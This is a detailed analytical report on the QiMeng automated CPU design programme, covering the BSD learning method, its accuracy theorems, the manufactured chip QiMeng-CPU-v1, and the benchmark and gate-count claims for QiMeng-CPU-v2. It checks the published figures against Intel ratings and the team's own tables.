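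This calculation requires the sizes of circuits that the program does not yet have. The program estimates the sizes by growing a rough diagram a few layers deep and adding the entropy of each unfinished leaf. Entropy measures how mixed a leaf's outputs are, and is 0 if they are all the same and 1 if half of them are 1s. The estimate improves as the diagram grows.

The program splits outputs in the same group on the same bits in the same order, which creates chances to merge leaves. In the adder, it splits both outputs on the top digits of the two input numbers, giving eight leaves. Two are constants, because two 0s never produce a final carry and two 1s always do. Four others equal the carry from the lower columns, and the last two are the inverse of that carry. (The published descriptions mislabel some of these cases but count them correctly.) After merging, the program has only two functions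 left to work out.

To find such matches, the program feeds the same sample of inputs (10,000 in the adder example) to two leaves and merges them if all the outputs agree. It then has to build everything below the merged leaf only once. The complete adder has 139 nodes. Cheng and colleagues estimate that it would have about 65,536 without grouping and merging, and with the bits in random order. They also tried ordinary decision trees on the CPU and report that these failed because a tree without merging grows too large.

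A textbook 8-bit adder has 40 gates, five per column. Each BSD node becomes a small multiplexer of three or four gates before any simplification, so the learned adder starts out several times as large as one an engineer would design. The method finds shared logic, but it does not include the techniques engineers use to make arithmetic circuits small.

### Why splitting cannot reduce accuracy

The team proves two theorems about the method. One is that the accuracy of a BSD never falls when the program splits a leaf.

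The proof compares the best guess before a split with the best guesses after it. Suppose 60% of the inputs reaching a leaf give 0, so the best constant guess is 0, with an accuracy of 60%. A split then divides the leaf into two equal halves, one in which 90% of the outputs are 0 and another in which 30% are. Guessing 0 in both halves would still be right 60% of the time, but guessing 1 in the second half is right 70% of the time there and raises the overall accuracy to 80%. The best pair of guesses can never be less accurate than the original guess, because the program can always keep that guess in both halves.

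The guarantee that accuracy never falls is weak, because a split may not raise it. In the multiplexer example, accuracy stayed at 75% while the program split two leaves. In a test of whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, always guessing "no" is right for all but one pair in 2³², and under uniform sampling accuracy does not improve along any path until the 64th and last split. The proof also assumes that each guess is the true majority value, but the program has to estimate that value from a sample.

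The theorem implies that accuracy eventually reaches 100%, because a diagram that tests every input bit is the whole truth table. For a CPU with 1,798 input bits, that could take 2¹⁷⁹⁸ leaves for each output. The practical claim is that the diagram becomes accurate long before it reaches that size, which depends on how regular the processor is. The theorem does not address that regularity. *QiMeng-CPU-v2* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless cites this earlier proof when it describes the predictor in its State-BSD method, which extends BSD with stored processor states, as 100% precise.

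### How far sampling limits merging errors

The other theorem is about merging, which can introduce errors. Two leaves may agree on every sampled input and still differ on some other one. Cheng and colleagues prove that the probability of a final error rate above δ is at most

T ÷ (K × δ)

where T is the number of merges and K is the number of samples per comparison. As K grows, this goes to zero.

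A bad merge is either unlikely or nearly harmless. If two functions differ on a fraction *r* of inputs, they pass K random comparisons with probability (1 − r)ᴷ. When *r* is large, a sample will almost certainly expose the difference, and when *r* is tiny, the merge will probably go through but cause few errors. The expected error is r(1 − r)ᴷ, which is largest when *r* is about 1/K and is always below 1/K. Markov's inequality turns this average into a limit on the probability of a large error, and multiplying by T accounts for all the merges. The limit applies to each merge separately, since an input can pass through several merged nodes and their errors can add up.

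The theorem is correct about the trend but gives no useful guarantee at the settings the team used. For the CPU, the program took at most a million samples per node, and the target error rate was 10⁻¹³. With these values, the formula gives an upper limit of ten million on a probability for a single merge, although no probability can exceed 1. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 10¹⁵ samples.

The formula gives a loose bound, and a direct calculation gives a tighter one. If we assume a million merges, since the final diagram has roughly one million nodes, and a million samples per comparison, we can be 99% confident that no merge joined two functions differing on more than about 2 inputs in 100,000. That is a respectable result for a statistical method, but still about 200 million times the target error rate. The theorems show that the method moves in the right direction, but evidence that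 a particular CPU is accurate has to come from testing it.

### What the accuracy figures mean

The accuracy target of 99.99999999999%, an error rate of 10⁻¹³, comes from the 10¹³ instructions in Intel's tests of the Pentium 4. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* reports that its CPU exceeded this target on validation tests after training on fewer than 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) examples.

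A circuit with an error rate of ε passes N independent random tests with a probability of about e^(−εN). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻¹³, a team therefore needs about 3 × 10¹³ tests without a failure, which is about 27 times the upper limit on the number of training examples. The team gives one billion as an example of a sufficient number of tests. If each test were as long as Intel's, a billion of them would show that the error rate is below about 3 × 10⁻¹³, with the same confidence.

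The reported accuracy also varies. In their 2026 review, Guan and colleagues report an accuracy of "up to" 99.9999999999999% for the first CPU, an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵. The 2024 paper equates the same percentage with an error rate of 10⁻¹³, so the two extra nines may come from a conversion error rather than a better result. Confirming 10⁻¹⁵ by random testing would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ tests.

Even at an error rate of 10⁻¹³, a chip that carries out 300 million instructions a second would make a mistake about once every nine hours if its inputs followed the same distribution as the test samples. In practice they would not. A logic error also depends on the input rather than on chance, and it happens every time that input recurs, so one program might run for years without triggering it while another triggers it thousands of times a second.

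The choice of samples therefore matters more than their number. RISC-V's BEQ instruction jumps to another part of the program if two registers hold the same value. Two different registers filled with random 32-bit numbers match on average once in 2³² cases, so the probability that a million uniform samples contain no match is about 0.9998. Given only "not equal" outputs, the learning program would produce a circuit that always outputs "not equal".

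The error would barely change the accuracy figure. Ten of the 32 bits in a BEQ instruction are fixed, so BEQ makes up one in 1,024 random instructions. A processor that never detected when two different registers held the same value would be wrong on about one random input in 4.5 trillion. Its accuracy would be 99.99999999998%, and its error rate would be within about a factor of two of the target, but it could not run most ordinary software. Even 2⁴⁰ uniform samples would probably not include an input that exposed the error.

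Besides uniform samples, the team uses the inputs and outputs of existing programs, including test cases that engineers wrote to check particular functions. Real programs often compare equal numbers, so these examples would quickly expose the fault in BEQ. But the accuracy figure then describes inputs like those in the test collection, whereas the formal definition measures accuracy over all possible inputs.

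The team handles faults that get through by continuing to test and repair the circuit. When the circuit fails a test, the program adds the failing case and more samples to its examples, and expands the diagram further. In a BSD, the program can follow a failing input to the leaf that gave the wrong output and split that leaf. This is an advantage over a neural network, where correcting one answer may disturb others. A diagram is also an exact logical object, so engineers can check parts of it with solvers.

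However, repair can start only after a test has found a fault, and faults can be hard to find. Aaronson gives the example of two functions, one that is 0 for every input and another that is 0 for every input except one. Someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot quickly rule out the second function, because the exception could be anywhere. A rare fault could therefore escape both the training examples and the tests.

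Engineers who test a chip by simulation face the same problem, but they know what each part of the design is for and can aim tests at likely trouble spots. Formal verification can cover every input, but Cheng and colleagues point out that it requires a formal specification, which their method was meant to do without. A formal specification of the instruction set could still be used to check the finished circuit independently, and would establish whether it is correct on the inputs that were not sampled.

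### The size of the search space

Cheng and colleagues describe the CPU as the largest object that a machine has designed, partly because of the number of alternatives. They count 1,798 input bits and 1,826 output bits, including the contents of registers. By the same calculation as for the 32-bit adder, the number of possible truth tables is

2^(1,826 × 2¹⁷⁹⁸)

The published value is 10 to the power 10⁵⁴⁰, but the formula gives about 10 to the power 10⁵⁴⁴, so the published exponent is too small by a factor of about 10,000. Leaving the 1,826 outputs out of the formula gives a result close to the published one, which may explain the difference. The paper also describes merging as cutting the number of nodes from 10 to the power 10⁵⁴⁰ to about a million, but the larger number counts possible functions, not nodes. Full decision trees for all the outputs would have about 10⁵⁴⁴ leaves, far fewer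 than 10 to the power 10⁵⁴⁰ but still far too many to build.

Neither value measures how hard the circuit was to design, because the count depends only on the numbers of inputs and outputs. A circuit with the same 1,798 inputs and 1,826 outputs, in which every output copies one of the inputs, belongs to a search space of the same size, but the BSD method would find it with one split per output.

The number of circuits of a realistic size is a better guide, because almost all of the functions in the larger count would need circuits too big to exist. The first CPU has about 4.3 million gates. If each gate has two inputs and can compute any of the 16 possible functions of them, there are at most about 10 to the power 62 million such circuits. The digits of that number would fill a few dozen thick books, whereas the published figure has so many digits that their count is a 541-digit number.

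Aaronson describes an algorithm by Bshouty and colleagues that shows how few examples could, in principle, identify the right circuit. At each step, it finds an input for which at least a third of the remaining candidate circuits give the wrong answer, and discards those circuits. Starting from all circuits of 4.3 million gates, it would need at most about 350 million inputs before a majority vote among the remaining circuits was right for every input. However, nobody knows a fast way to find each of those inputs. BSD avoids this computation by sampling at random and using the regularity of processors, but it does not guarantee an exact answer.

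## The manufactured chip: QiMeng-CPU-v1

The theorems about BSD don't establish whether a particular circuit works, so that requires testing, and for the first CPU the team had a physical chip to test. Cheng and colleagues sent the design to a factory in December 2021, three and a half years before the QiMeng announcement. The chip is the programme's strongest physical evidence, but only for the search method of 2021, which used no language model.

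### What the chip has run

QiMeng-CPU-v1 is a 32-bit processor that uses the RISC-V 32IA instruction set. The "I" stands for the basic whole-number instructions. The "A" adds atomic instructions, which Linux needs and which read and change a value in memory without anything else altering it in between. The chip has no multiply instruction and no hardware for fractional numbers, so programs multiply and work with fractions using longer sequences of simple instructions. The chip was made with a 65-nanometre process, which dates from the mid-2000s, and runs at 300 MHz once packaged.

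Before tape-out, the team checked the netlist on FPGAs. The finished chip booted Linux 5.15 and ran SPEC CINT 2000, a suite of twelve programs that includes the file compressor gzip and a C compiler. The team published gzip's screen output but used the suite only to check that the chip works, so there are no SPEC scores to compare with those of other processors.

Starting Linux is a demanding test because the processor has to respond to interrupts, keep time and switch between the kernel and ordinary programs. One wrong jump among many millions of instructions can stop the boot. A chip that failed to recognise equal numbers would fail early in the process, but a much rarer fault could go unnoticed.

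The FPGA tests had already exercised the same logic. The manufactured chip showed that a circuit generated this way can go through ordinary layout and production and run at 300 MHz. All the published measurements come from the team itself.

### What people and existing tools supplied

The Institute of Computing Technology describes the chip as "designed without human intervention", which is fair for one part of the work, the logic of the processor core.

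| Part of the work | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Instruction set | Public RISC-V documents |
| Correct answers to learn from | A simulator or an existing CPU, plus engineers' test programs |
| Choice of registers to track | The instruction set and the team |
| Logic of the core | The BSD program |
| Clock generator, Ethernet and SD-card controllers | Separate blocks, outside the generated core |
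| Conversion of the Verilog into a netlist | Commercial design software |
| Layout | Conventional physical design, run with scripts |

Cheng and colleagues say the correct answers can come from a simulator such as QEMU, an open-source program that lets one kind of computer run software written for another. QEMU's programmers had already written code that carries out every RISC-V instruction, so a complete description of the processor's behaviour existed in a form that a computer could run. The BSD program turned that behaviour into gates without anyone writing hardware code. This is useful, but narrower than working out from a written manual what a processor should do. For a new instruction set, somebody would first have to write the simulator.

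The learning program also received more than the "external" observations the team describes. Its inputs include the program counter (the address of the current instruction) and the other registers, which are inside a processor. A reader of Slashdot's *Chinese Researchers Used AI To Design RISC-V CPU In Under 5 Hours* (2023) suggested attaching probes to an unknown chip and using the method to work out what the chip does. As published, the method could not do this, because probes on a chip's pins do not reveal its registers. With the registers hidden, the same visible input can lead to different outputs, so the task is no longer to learn a fixed Boolean function.

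Once the core was complete, the program wrote it out as Verilog by visiting every node of the diagram, and the design then went through the usual steps towards manufacturing. The BSD method could not have produced the clock generator, because it is partly an analogue circuit and no truth table describes it.

### "Comparable to an Intel 486"

The early papers compare the chip with an Intel 486SX on a chart of Dhrystone results. The chart covers processors from the 1980s 386 to a Core i7, so a twofold difference looks small on it. In their 2025 paper on the successor, Cheng and colleagues give the first chip's score as 16,200 runs per second, or 9.2 DMIPS.

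The team did not say which 486SX it meant. TechPowerUp (2023), a hardware news site, noted that Intel's chip came in 16, 25 and 33 MHz versions. Intel also made a 20 MHz version, the slowest 486SX listed in its 1990s data sheet *32-Bit Processor Benchmarks*. The last two columns below are derived from Intel's ratings and, for the QiMeng chip, from the assumption that the team ran the test at the full 300 MHz.

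| Processor | Clock (MHz) | DMIPS | DMIPS per MHz | Clock ticks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 386DX-25 | 25 | 8.0 | 0.32 | 1,800 |
| Intel 386DX-33 | 33 | 11.4 | 0.35 | 1,600 |
| Intel 486SX-20 | 20 | 16.5 | 0.83 | 690 |
| Intel 486SX-25 | 25 | 20.2 | 0.81 | 700 |
| Intel 486SX-33 | 33 | 26.9 | 0.82 | 700 |
| QiMeng-CPU-v1 | 300 | 9.2 | 0.03 | 18,500 |

These numbers place QiMeng-CPU-v1 among the 386s. It scores 56% as high as the 20 MHz 486SX and about a third as high as the 33 MHz version. Intel did not list the 16 MHz version, but scaling down from 20 MHz gives about 13 DMIPS, still well ahead of QiMeng-CPU-v1.

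Intel's ratings may overstate its chips' performance because they come from version 1.1 of Dhrystone, in which an optimising compiler can skip some of the work. Aburto (1993), in *Dhrystone 2.1 and 1.1 MIPS Results*, passed on a warning from the benchmark's author against relying on version 1.1, but also found that the two versions gave very similar results when the compiler did not optimise the code. If the QiMeng team used version 2, some of the gap could be due to the compilers. But the 20 MHz 486SX's score would have to fall by 44% to match the QiMeng chip's, and the QiMeng team had compilers with decades more development. The evidence supports placing the QiMeng chip within a factor of two or three of a 486SX, but probably nothing more precise.

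Adjusting for clock speed makes the comparison much less favourable to the QiMeng chip. The 20 MHz 486SX does about 27 times as much work per tick, so most of the QiMeng chip's speed comes from modern manufacturing, which lets it run at 300 MHz. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Researchers Used AI to Design RISC-V CPU in Under 5 Hours*, the chip was also only slightly faster than an Acorn Archimedes A3010, a home computer with a 12 MHz ARM processor. The 486 has a more complicated instruction set, so a human-designed RISC-V core is a closer comparison. The RISC-V website gives 1.72 DMIPS per MHz for the Rocket core, or about 330 ticks per benchmark run, against 18,500 for the QiMeng chip.

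Rocket can start at most one instruction per tick, so a Dhrystone run on it takes no more than about 330 instructions. The QiMeng chip needs somewhat more because it has to multiply and divide in software. Each instruction must still take tens of ticks, although the 2025 paper calls the chip a single-cycle design, meaning one that completes an instruction every tick.

The most likely cause of the low score is time spent waiting for memory. The published breakdown of the core lists logic and registers but no cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The 486SX had 8 kilobytes of cache. Fifty clock ticks at 300 MHz last about 170 nanoseconds, a plausible time for one access to an external memory chip. Experiments on the second CPU also support this explanation. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the part that predicts data from memory, the second CPU's score fell to 16,220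 runs per second, almost the same as the first chip's. If memory is the cause, the low score is due more to what surrounds the learned logic than to the logic itself, and a conventional cache might have removed much of the gap.

The chip's slowness also limits how thoroughly anyone could test it. It carries out roughly 5 million instructions a second, so running the 3 × 10¹³ error-free instructions needed to confirm the target error rate would take more than two months.

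### Four million gates

*Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* reports that the core has 4,272,680 gates. It also converts the 486's 1.2 million transistors into about 300,000 gates, so the learned design is some 14 times as large, despite having a simpler instruction set and no cache. The team presents the size as an achievement, since the largest earlier circuit in its comparison had about 2,500 gates. Size is a reasonable measure of how much logic the method can handle without losing accuracy, but it counts against the quality of the design, because engineers try to do the same job with fewer gates. In one group of outputs, the logic for a single bit uses 33,224 gates.

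The gate count seems too high for the size of the chip. According to Cheng and colleagues, the core's combinational logic covers 0.264 square millimetres. Divided among 4.27 million gates, that leaves about 0.06 square micrometres for each, but even a simple two-input gate takes up more than 1 square micrometre in a 65-nanometre process. The area has room for perhaps 200,000 gates. The registers take up 6 or 7 square micrometres per stored bit, which looks normal and suggests that the areas are right and that the gate count refers to something other than the physical gates on the chip.

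The four million figure probably counts the gates in the circuit as the BSD program generated it, before commercial software simplified the circuit and removed about 95% of them. If so, the finished core would have no more gates than a 486 and would owe much of its compactness to that software. The published figures are not enough to confirm this.

### Five hours against 5,000 hours

The team claims that its method shortens the design cycle by about 1,000 times. The figure comes from comparing the program's five hours with the 5,000 hours of labour that people spent designing CPU-Man, a processor built to the same specification and whose registers behave identically.

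Ten engineers sharing the 5,000 hours would finish in about three months, roughly 400 times as long as the program's run. The program ran on 68 servers with two 20-core processors each, so its five hours amount to 13,600 hours on a single core, or about two weeks on one server. That computing time would still cost much less than two and a half years of an engineer's salary.

Both figures cover only the core. Cheng and colleagues left out the chip's other blocks and the layout, which is fair because both designs would need them. The computer therefore did not produce a finished layout in five hours, a feat one Slashdot reader found unbelievable. But the five hours also exclude any unsuccessful runs and the work on the simulator and test programs, while the 5,000 hours include writing and checking the human design from start to finish.

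To support the figure of 5,000 hours, the team cites the K486, a 486-compatible processor whose verification alone took 190 days. The team converts the 190 days to 4,560 hours by counting 24 hours a day, so the closeness to 5,000 working hours is a coincidence. The K486 also had to reproduce Intel's far more complex instruction set.

The comparison covers only design time, not CPU-Man's speed, area or power. These matter because a fast core that took 5,000 hours to design may be more useful to a customer than a slow one that took five. A company that wanted a basic RISC-V processor in 2021 could also have downloaded Rocket, whose design is free to use. The method would save the most time for someone who had a simulator for an unusual instruction set but no existing core to start from. The team writes that the method would work for other instruction sets, but QiMeng-CPU-v1 tests it on only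 one.

### The von Neumann claim

Cheng and colleagues also claim that their method "autonomously discovers human knowledge of the von Neumann architecture". In 1945 John von Neumann described a computer with a control unit, an arithmetic unit and a single memory for programs and data, and most computers still follow this plan. The team examined the finished diagram and found that the program had generated the control logic first and the arithmetic logic below it. Further down, the control part divided into an instruction decoder and a unit that manages access privileges. The arithmetic part contained the circuits for calculation and for moving data to and from memory.

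Shared memory, the feature most people associate with the von Neumann architecture, was part of the task from the start. The program received an instruction and a program counter as inputs and had to produce the next program counter. As one Slashdot reader objected, starting from a central memory outside the processor "kind of makes that the only architecture".

The separation of control from arithmetic is more interesting, because nobody told the program which input bits were which. The rule for choosing splits does not always put control first, and in the multiplexer example it passed over the selector. In a processor, though, a few instruction bits affect nearly all of the outputs, so it makes sense that a search for accuracy would find them early. Those bits have this influence because the designers of RISC-V gave each instruction a fixed field that identifies its type. The program recovered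 a division that people had built into the instruction set, which falls well short of inventing an architecture but is a good sign that the learned circuit is orderly enough for people to read. The team also chose the labels for the diagram's regions, and the diagram includes no measure of how cleanly those regions separate.

The team's second example of discovered design knowledge is a variant that runs at 600 MHz. It splits its work into two pipeline stages, so each clock cycle covers only about half of the logic and the clock can run up to twice as fast. The team, rather than the program, determined the split by taking the internal states of an existing pipelined CPU and adding them to the inputs and outputs. These states fixed what each stage had to pass to the next, and the program filled in the logic on either side. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this reliance on an existing design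 and name pipelining without such prior knowledge as the next step.

TechPowerUp merged two different designs when it reported that the manufactured chip runs at 300 MHz "with up to 600 MHz being possible". The 600 MHz variant would not necessarily be twice as fast in use, because a faster clock does not shorten the wait for memory. The team's later pipelining method automatically chooses where to divide the pipeline. The Institute of Computing Technology puts the method's throughput gain over manual pipelines at 31%, slightly below the 37% that Zhang and colleagues report.

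### An old technique under a new name?

One reader familiar with decision diagrams, commenting in the forum below TechPowerUp's *Chinese Research Team Uses AI to Design a Processor in 5 Hours*, accused the team of presenting a variant of a decades-old technique as AI. The reader wrote that chip designers have long used such diagrams to simplify and check circuits, and that building a circuit is easy once its truth table is known.

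The complaint about the AI label is fair, since most people now take AI to mean neural networks and QiMeng-CPU-v1 involved none. Fitting a function to examples is still machine learning in the ordinary technical sense. The complaint about novelty is weaker, because the BSD program started with only a sample of the truth table's rows.

The team's best argument for its method is that other methods failed at the same task. In the IJCAI paper, the team replaced BSD with several alternatives and kept the rest of the procedure. Neural networks could fit the examples, but their error rates stayed far above 10⁻¹³, and they lost more accuracy when converted into gates. Reinforcement learning almost never produced a design good enough to earn a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The language models could take only one example at a time, because a single input and output took up 2,000 tokens,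 the units in which such models process text. These results support using BSD to learn from raw bits, but they are a poor test of language models, which would normally work from the RISC-V manual and write Verilog.

Woz Ahmed, a former chief strategy officer of the British chip designer Imagination Technologies, told Lu in *China looks to AI-generated chip design as US tightens EDA chokehold* that the chip was a first step. He said the real test would be to set "aggressive design constraints with a new process" and include complex ready-made blocks. Automation would then have to match experienced engineers on performance, power and area, and on how easily a factory could make and test the chip.

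QiMeng-CPU-v1 was not put to that test. The team used a mature manufacturing process and kept the more complex blocks outside the generated core. The program searched for a correct circuit with a compact diagram and had no target for speed or power. The IJCAI paper leaves performance to future work and suggests improving it "with human knowledge", for example by giving the program a library of ready-made circuit modules.

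## FPGA and simulation tests: QiMeng-CPU-v2

QiMeng-CPU-v1 carries out one instruction at a time and probably spends most of its clock cycles waiting for memory. The team wanted its successor, QiMeng-CPU-v2, to be a superscalar design that could start up to four instructions in the same cycle. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues report in *Automated Superscalar Processor Design by Learning Data Dependencies* that QiMeng-CPU-v2 is about 380 times as fast as the first CPU and comparable to Arm's Cortex-A53. The conference paper appeared in August 2025, three months after a nearly identical preprint. All the measurements come from an FPGA or simulation, so they are weaker evidence of speed than measurements on a manufactured chip would be.

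### Two instructions that depend on each other

A superscalar processor has several arithmetic units and can use them in the same tick, provided the instructions do not need each other's results. Suppose a program contains these two instructions, where r1 to r5 are registers:

1. r1 = r3 + r4
2. r2 = r5 + r1

If r3 is 6, r4 is 7 and r5 is 2, the first instruction gives 13 and the second gives 15. The second cannot start until the 13 is ready, even if another arithmetic unit is free. Engineers call this a read-after-write dependency.

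Most superscalar processors look for other instructions to run in the meantime. Another option is value prediction, first proposed in 1996. The processor predicts the missing value, for example from the first instruction's previous result, and starts the second instruction early. State-BSD, the method behind QiMeng-CPU-v2, is a form of value prediction.

The original BSD method cannot do this because it only learns combinational logic. The first CPU's circuit works from one instruction and the current registers, and it keeps no record of earlier instructions to help predict a value. A BSD could in principle learn one function that takes two instructions and returns both results, but the signal might then have to pass through two adders in a row, which would slow the clock. The circuit would also still lack any data that had not yet arrived from memory.

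### How State-BSD works

The method starts from a finished single-cycle processor, which BSD can produce. It adds a predictor that examines the next few instructions in each tick and determines how many can start together. The team chose the overall arrangement of four arithmetic units and three sub-predictors, each with a 2-kilobyte (KB) buffer. One sub-predictor supplies data from memory, another the contents of registers, and the third the program counter. An instruction can start early only if the sub-predictors can supply every value it still needs.

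The first task is to decide what to keep in the buffers. A processor goes through far too many internal states to store them all, and the predictor has only one or two ticks to respond, which rules out a neural network. The team uses simulated annealing to find a small set of states that programs reuse often. The search begins with a random set. It replays programs in a software simulator and counts how often the value an instruction needs is already in the set. It then changes the set slightly and counts again. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a worse set with probability

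P = e^(−ΔE ÷ T)

where ΔE measures how much worse the new set is, and T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. Suppose a change raises the share of missing values from 40% to 42%, so that ΔE is 0.02. At a temperature of 0.05, the search accepts the change 67% of the time. At 0.005, it does so only 2% of the time. The search finishes before manufacture, and the processor contains only its result, a circuit that picks out the chosen states and a buffer that holds them.

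Next, a BSD learns to work out the needed value from the current instruction and the contents of the buffer. It also has an extra output bit with which it can decline to predict. The simulator provides the correct values during training. For every possible input, the finished circuit has to satisfy the condition

(prediction = correct value) or (extra bit = "decline")

This condition guarantees only correctness. A circuit that always declined to answer would satisfy it but save no time, so the speed depends on how often the circuit can answer.

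Finally, an SMT solver, the kind of program that QiMeng-Xpiler uses to repair software, checks the predictor. If the predictor can give a wrong value, the team trains it on more examples and runs the solver again. This check is much stronger than the random sampling behind the first CPU's accuracy figure, because a solver covers every input.

A solver needs a formal definition of the correct value, however, and Cheng and colleagues describe only an oracle that supplies examples. They may have used the single-cycle processor as the reference, since its circuit can be expressed exactly in logic. In that case the solver would show that the new processor matches the old one, including any errors in it.

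### Wrong predictions and missed predictions

Suppose 100 instructions need a value, and the buffer contains enough information to work out 80 of them. If the predictor supplies 70 values, all correct, its coverage is 70% and its precision, the share of supplied values that are correct, is 100%. Its recall, the share of the 80 predictable values that it supplied, is 87.5%.

The ten values it could have supplied but did not are false negatives. According to Cheng and colleagues, each delays the program by one clock cycle but does not change the answer. A false positive puts a wrong value into the program, and later calculations can spread the error. At a billion instructions a second and 70% coverage, a precision of 99.9999% would mean 700 wrong values every second. The team therefore accepts lower recall to reach 100% precision.

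In conventional value prediction, the processor compares each predicted value with the true one when it arrives. If they differ, it discards the work based on the prediction and redoes it. Cheng and colleagues describe no such recovery step in QiMeng-CPU-v2, so a wrong value would make execution fail.

The predictor must be 100% precise, and a circuit can be right for every input only if the instruction and the buffer already determine the answer. The "prediction" is therefore an early lookup or calculation of the value, not a guess.

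### The tests

The team tested the design on a Xilinx ZCU104 FPGA board and in commercial simulation software. The processor started Linux, ran programs from the SPEC suite and executed more than 10¹² instructions correctly. If those instructions were independent random tests, they would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3 × 10⁻¹², a limit 30 times the first CPU's target. Real programs repeat many instructions, so the actual assurance is weaker, but the solver's check of the predictor adds some assurance that the first CPU did not have.

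In simulation, the processor completes about 6.29 million Dhrystone runs per second, or 3,580 DMIPS. The team reports this as 382 times the first CPU's score. The published scores give a ratio of 388, so the team probably used the rounded value of 6.2 million that also appears in the paper. Cheng and colleagues list CoreMark, a newer benchmark for small processors, among their tests, but they publish no scores for it or for SPEC, so the speed claim depends entirely on Dhrystone.

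Cheng and colleagues also compare the learned predictor, which has a coverage of 70.47%, with a human-designed one for a processor of the same architecture, which has a coverage of 74.9%. They conclude that State-BSD finds 94% of the opportunities for parallel execution that human designers find. But 94% is the ratio of the two totals, and the two predictors may succeed on partly different instructions. Cheng and colleagues do not name the human-designed predictor or cite a description of it, so it is hard to tell how good it was.

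Elsewhere in the paper, the coverage of the same design with 2 KB buffers is 86.7%, which would put it well ahead of the human-designed predictor. The two percentages may measure different things. The 86.7% could be the share of individual values that the predictor supplies, and the 70.47% the share of instructions for which it supplies every value. If successes were independent, the predictor would supply both values for 75% of instructions that need two, and all three for 65% of instructions that need three; 70.47% lies between these. Alternatively, the 70.47% could be an average over many programs and the 86.7% the result for Dhrystone alone.

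### Where the speed comes from

Tom's Hardware's *China claims to have developed the world's first AI-designed processor* (2025) described the step from the first CPU to the second as a "23-year leap", from the 486 of 1989 to the A53 of 2012. The team's experiments suggest that most of the gain has little to do with running several instructions at once. Cheng and colleagues tested each sub-predictor with its prediction circuit off, with it on, and with a perfect predictor that exists only in simulation.

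| Sub-predictor | Runs per second without it | With it | With a perfect one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program counter | 9,655,000 | 9,962,000 | 10,160,000 | 3% |
| Registers | 5,973,000 | 6,267,000 | 6,647,000 | 5% |
| Data from memory | 16,220 | 3,986,000 | 3,986,000 | 246-fold |

The register predictor, which handles cases like the two additions above, adds only 5% to the processor's speed, while the memory predictor makes it 246 times as fast. These experiments cannot all have used the same set-up, because even the perfect memory predictor scores lower than the complete processor. This makes comparisons between rows unreliable, but the difference in the last column is too large for this to matter much.

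The memory predictor closely resembles an ordinary data cache. It keeps reusable data in a small buffer next to the processor. Because it can never be wrong, the data it supplies must follow from what is in the buffer. Cheng and colleagues write that their way of choosing what to store was inspired by "least recently used" methods, a standard rule for deciding what a cache should discard.

Their experiments with buffers of different sizes point the same way. The last column of the table below comes from their formula for the effect of coverage:

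new CPI = C × L + (1 − C) × old CPI

Here C is the coverage and L is the number of ticks a predicted instruction takes. Even if predicted instructions took no time, the processor's speedup would be at most 1 ÷ (1 − C).

| Buffer size | Runs per second | Reported gain | Coverage | Largest gain the formula allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44,000 | – | 0% | – |
| 128 bytes | 95,390 | 2.17× | 12.8% | 1.15× |
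| 256 bytes | 112,100 | 2.55× | 16.5% | 1.20× |
| 512 bytes | 242,500 | 5.51× | 29.7% | 1.42× |
| 1 KB | 336,800 | 7.66× | 35.7% | 1.56× |
| 2 KB | 6,285,000 | 142× | 86.7% | 7.5× |
| 4 KB | 6,289,000 | 143× | 86.8% | 7.6× |

(The published table gives the last two scores as a tenth of these values, which contradicts both its own ratios and the headline result.)

Every reported gain exceeds the formula's limit. The formula assumes that the instructions the predictor covers are no slower than the rest. If the predictor mostly covers instructions that would otherwise wait a long time for memory, each correct prediction saves far more time than average, which would explain the gains.

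The jump in speed between 1 KB and 2 KB also looks like the behaviour of a cache. Doubling the buffer from 1 KB makes the processor almost 19 times as fast, and doubling it again has almost no effect, as happens when the data a program uses repeatedly only just fit. Dhrystone reuses a small set of data, so 2 KB could well be enough for it. Larger programs would need more space and would probably gain less.

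The added arithmetic units and a faster clock would explain only part of the overall gain. Four arithmetic units can at most quadruple the number of instructions per tick. If the simulated clock ran at 1.5 gigahertz (GHz), it was five times as fast as the first CPU's. Together these account for a factor of 20 at most, so the remaining factor of about 19 would have to come from less waiting.

The predictor may still make better use of its 2 KB than a conventional cache would, because its rule for choosing what to store comes from a search over example programs. Cheng and colleagues don't report testing the same processor with an ordinary 2 KB data cache in place of the memory predictor. Without that comparison, much of the 23-year leap could be due to caching, which the 486 already had. Even the 486SX came with an 8 KB cache.

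### The clock speed behind the Cortex-A53 comparison

Arm licenses the Cortex-A53 processor design to chipmakers, who have run it at speeds from 400 MHz to 2.3 GHz. Texas Instruments (2023), one of those chipmakers, notes that Dhrystone scores rise in proportion to clock speed, so no single score represents the A53. A user of Arm's online forum, in *Inquire about the official DMIPS/MHz value for Cortex A53*, could not find an official rating but found unofficial ones of about 2.3 DMIPS per MHz. At that rate, an A53 would match QiMeng-CPU-v2's 6.29 million runs per second at about 1.56 GHz. Its score would be about a quarter of QiMeng-CPU-v2's at 400 MHz and almost 50% higher than QiMeng-CPU-v2's at 2.3 GHz.

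Cheng and colleagues do not give their own processor's clock speed in the simulation. An FPGA could not run this kind of design nearly fast enough to reach the score, so the score must be based on the clock speed of a future chip. For comparison, *An 8-Core MIPS-Compatible Processor in 32/28 nm Bulk CMOS* (2013) describes a human-designed Chinese processor, made with the same generation of manufacturing technology, that ran at 1.0 to 1.5 GHz.

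In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report a CPI (clock cycles per instruction) of about 2.3 on the FPGA, a figure the conference paper omits. That is fewer than one instruction every two cycles, which is surprisingly poor for a superscalar processor. The figure also does not match the Dhrystone score. The table shows what the score would imply at several clock speeds, assuming about 330 instructions per Dhrystone run, the estimate used for the first CPU.

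| Assumed clock | Ticks per run | DMIPS per MHz | CPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 GHz | 143 | 4.0 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 GHz | 238 | 2.4 | 0.72 |
| 2.1 GHz | 334 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 4.8 GHz | 763 | 0.75 | 2.3 |

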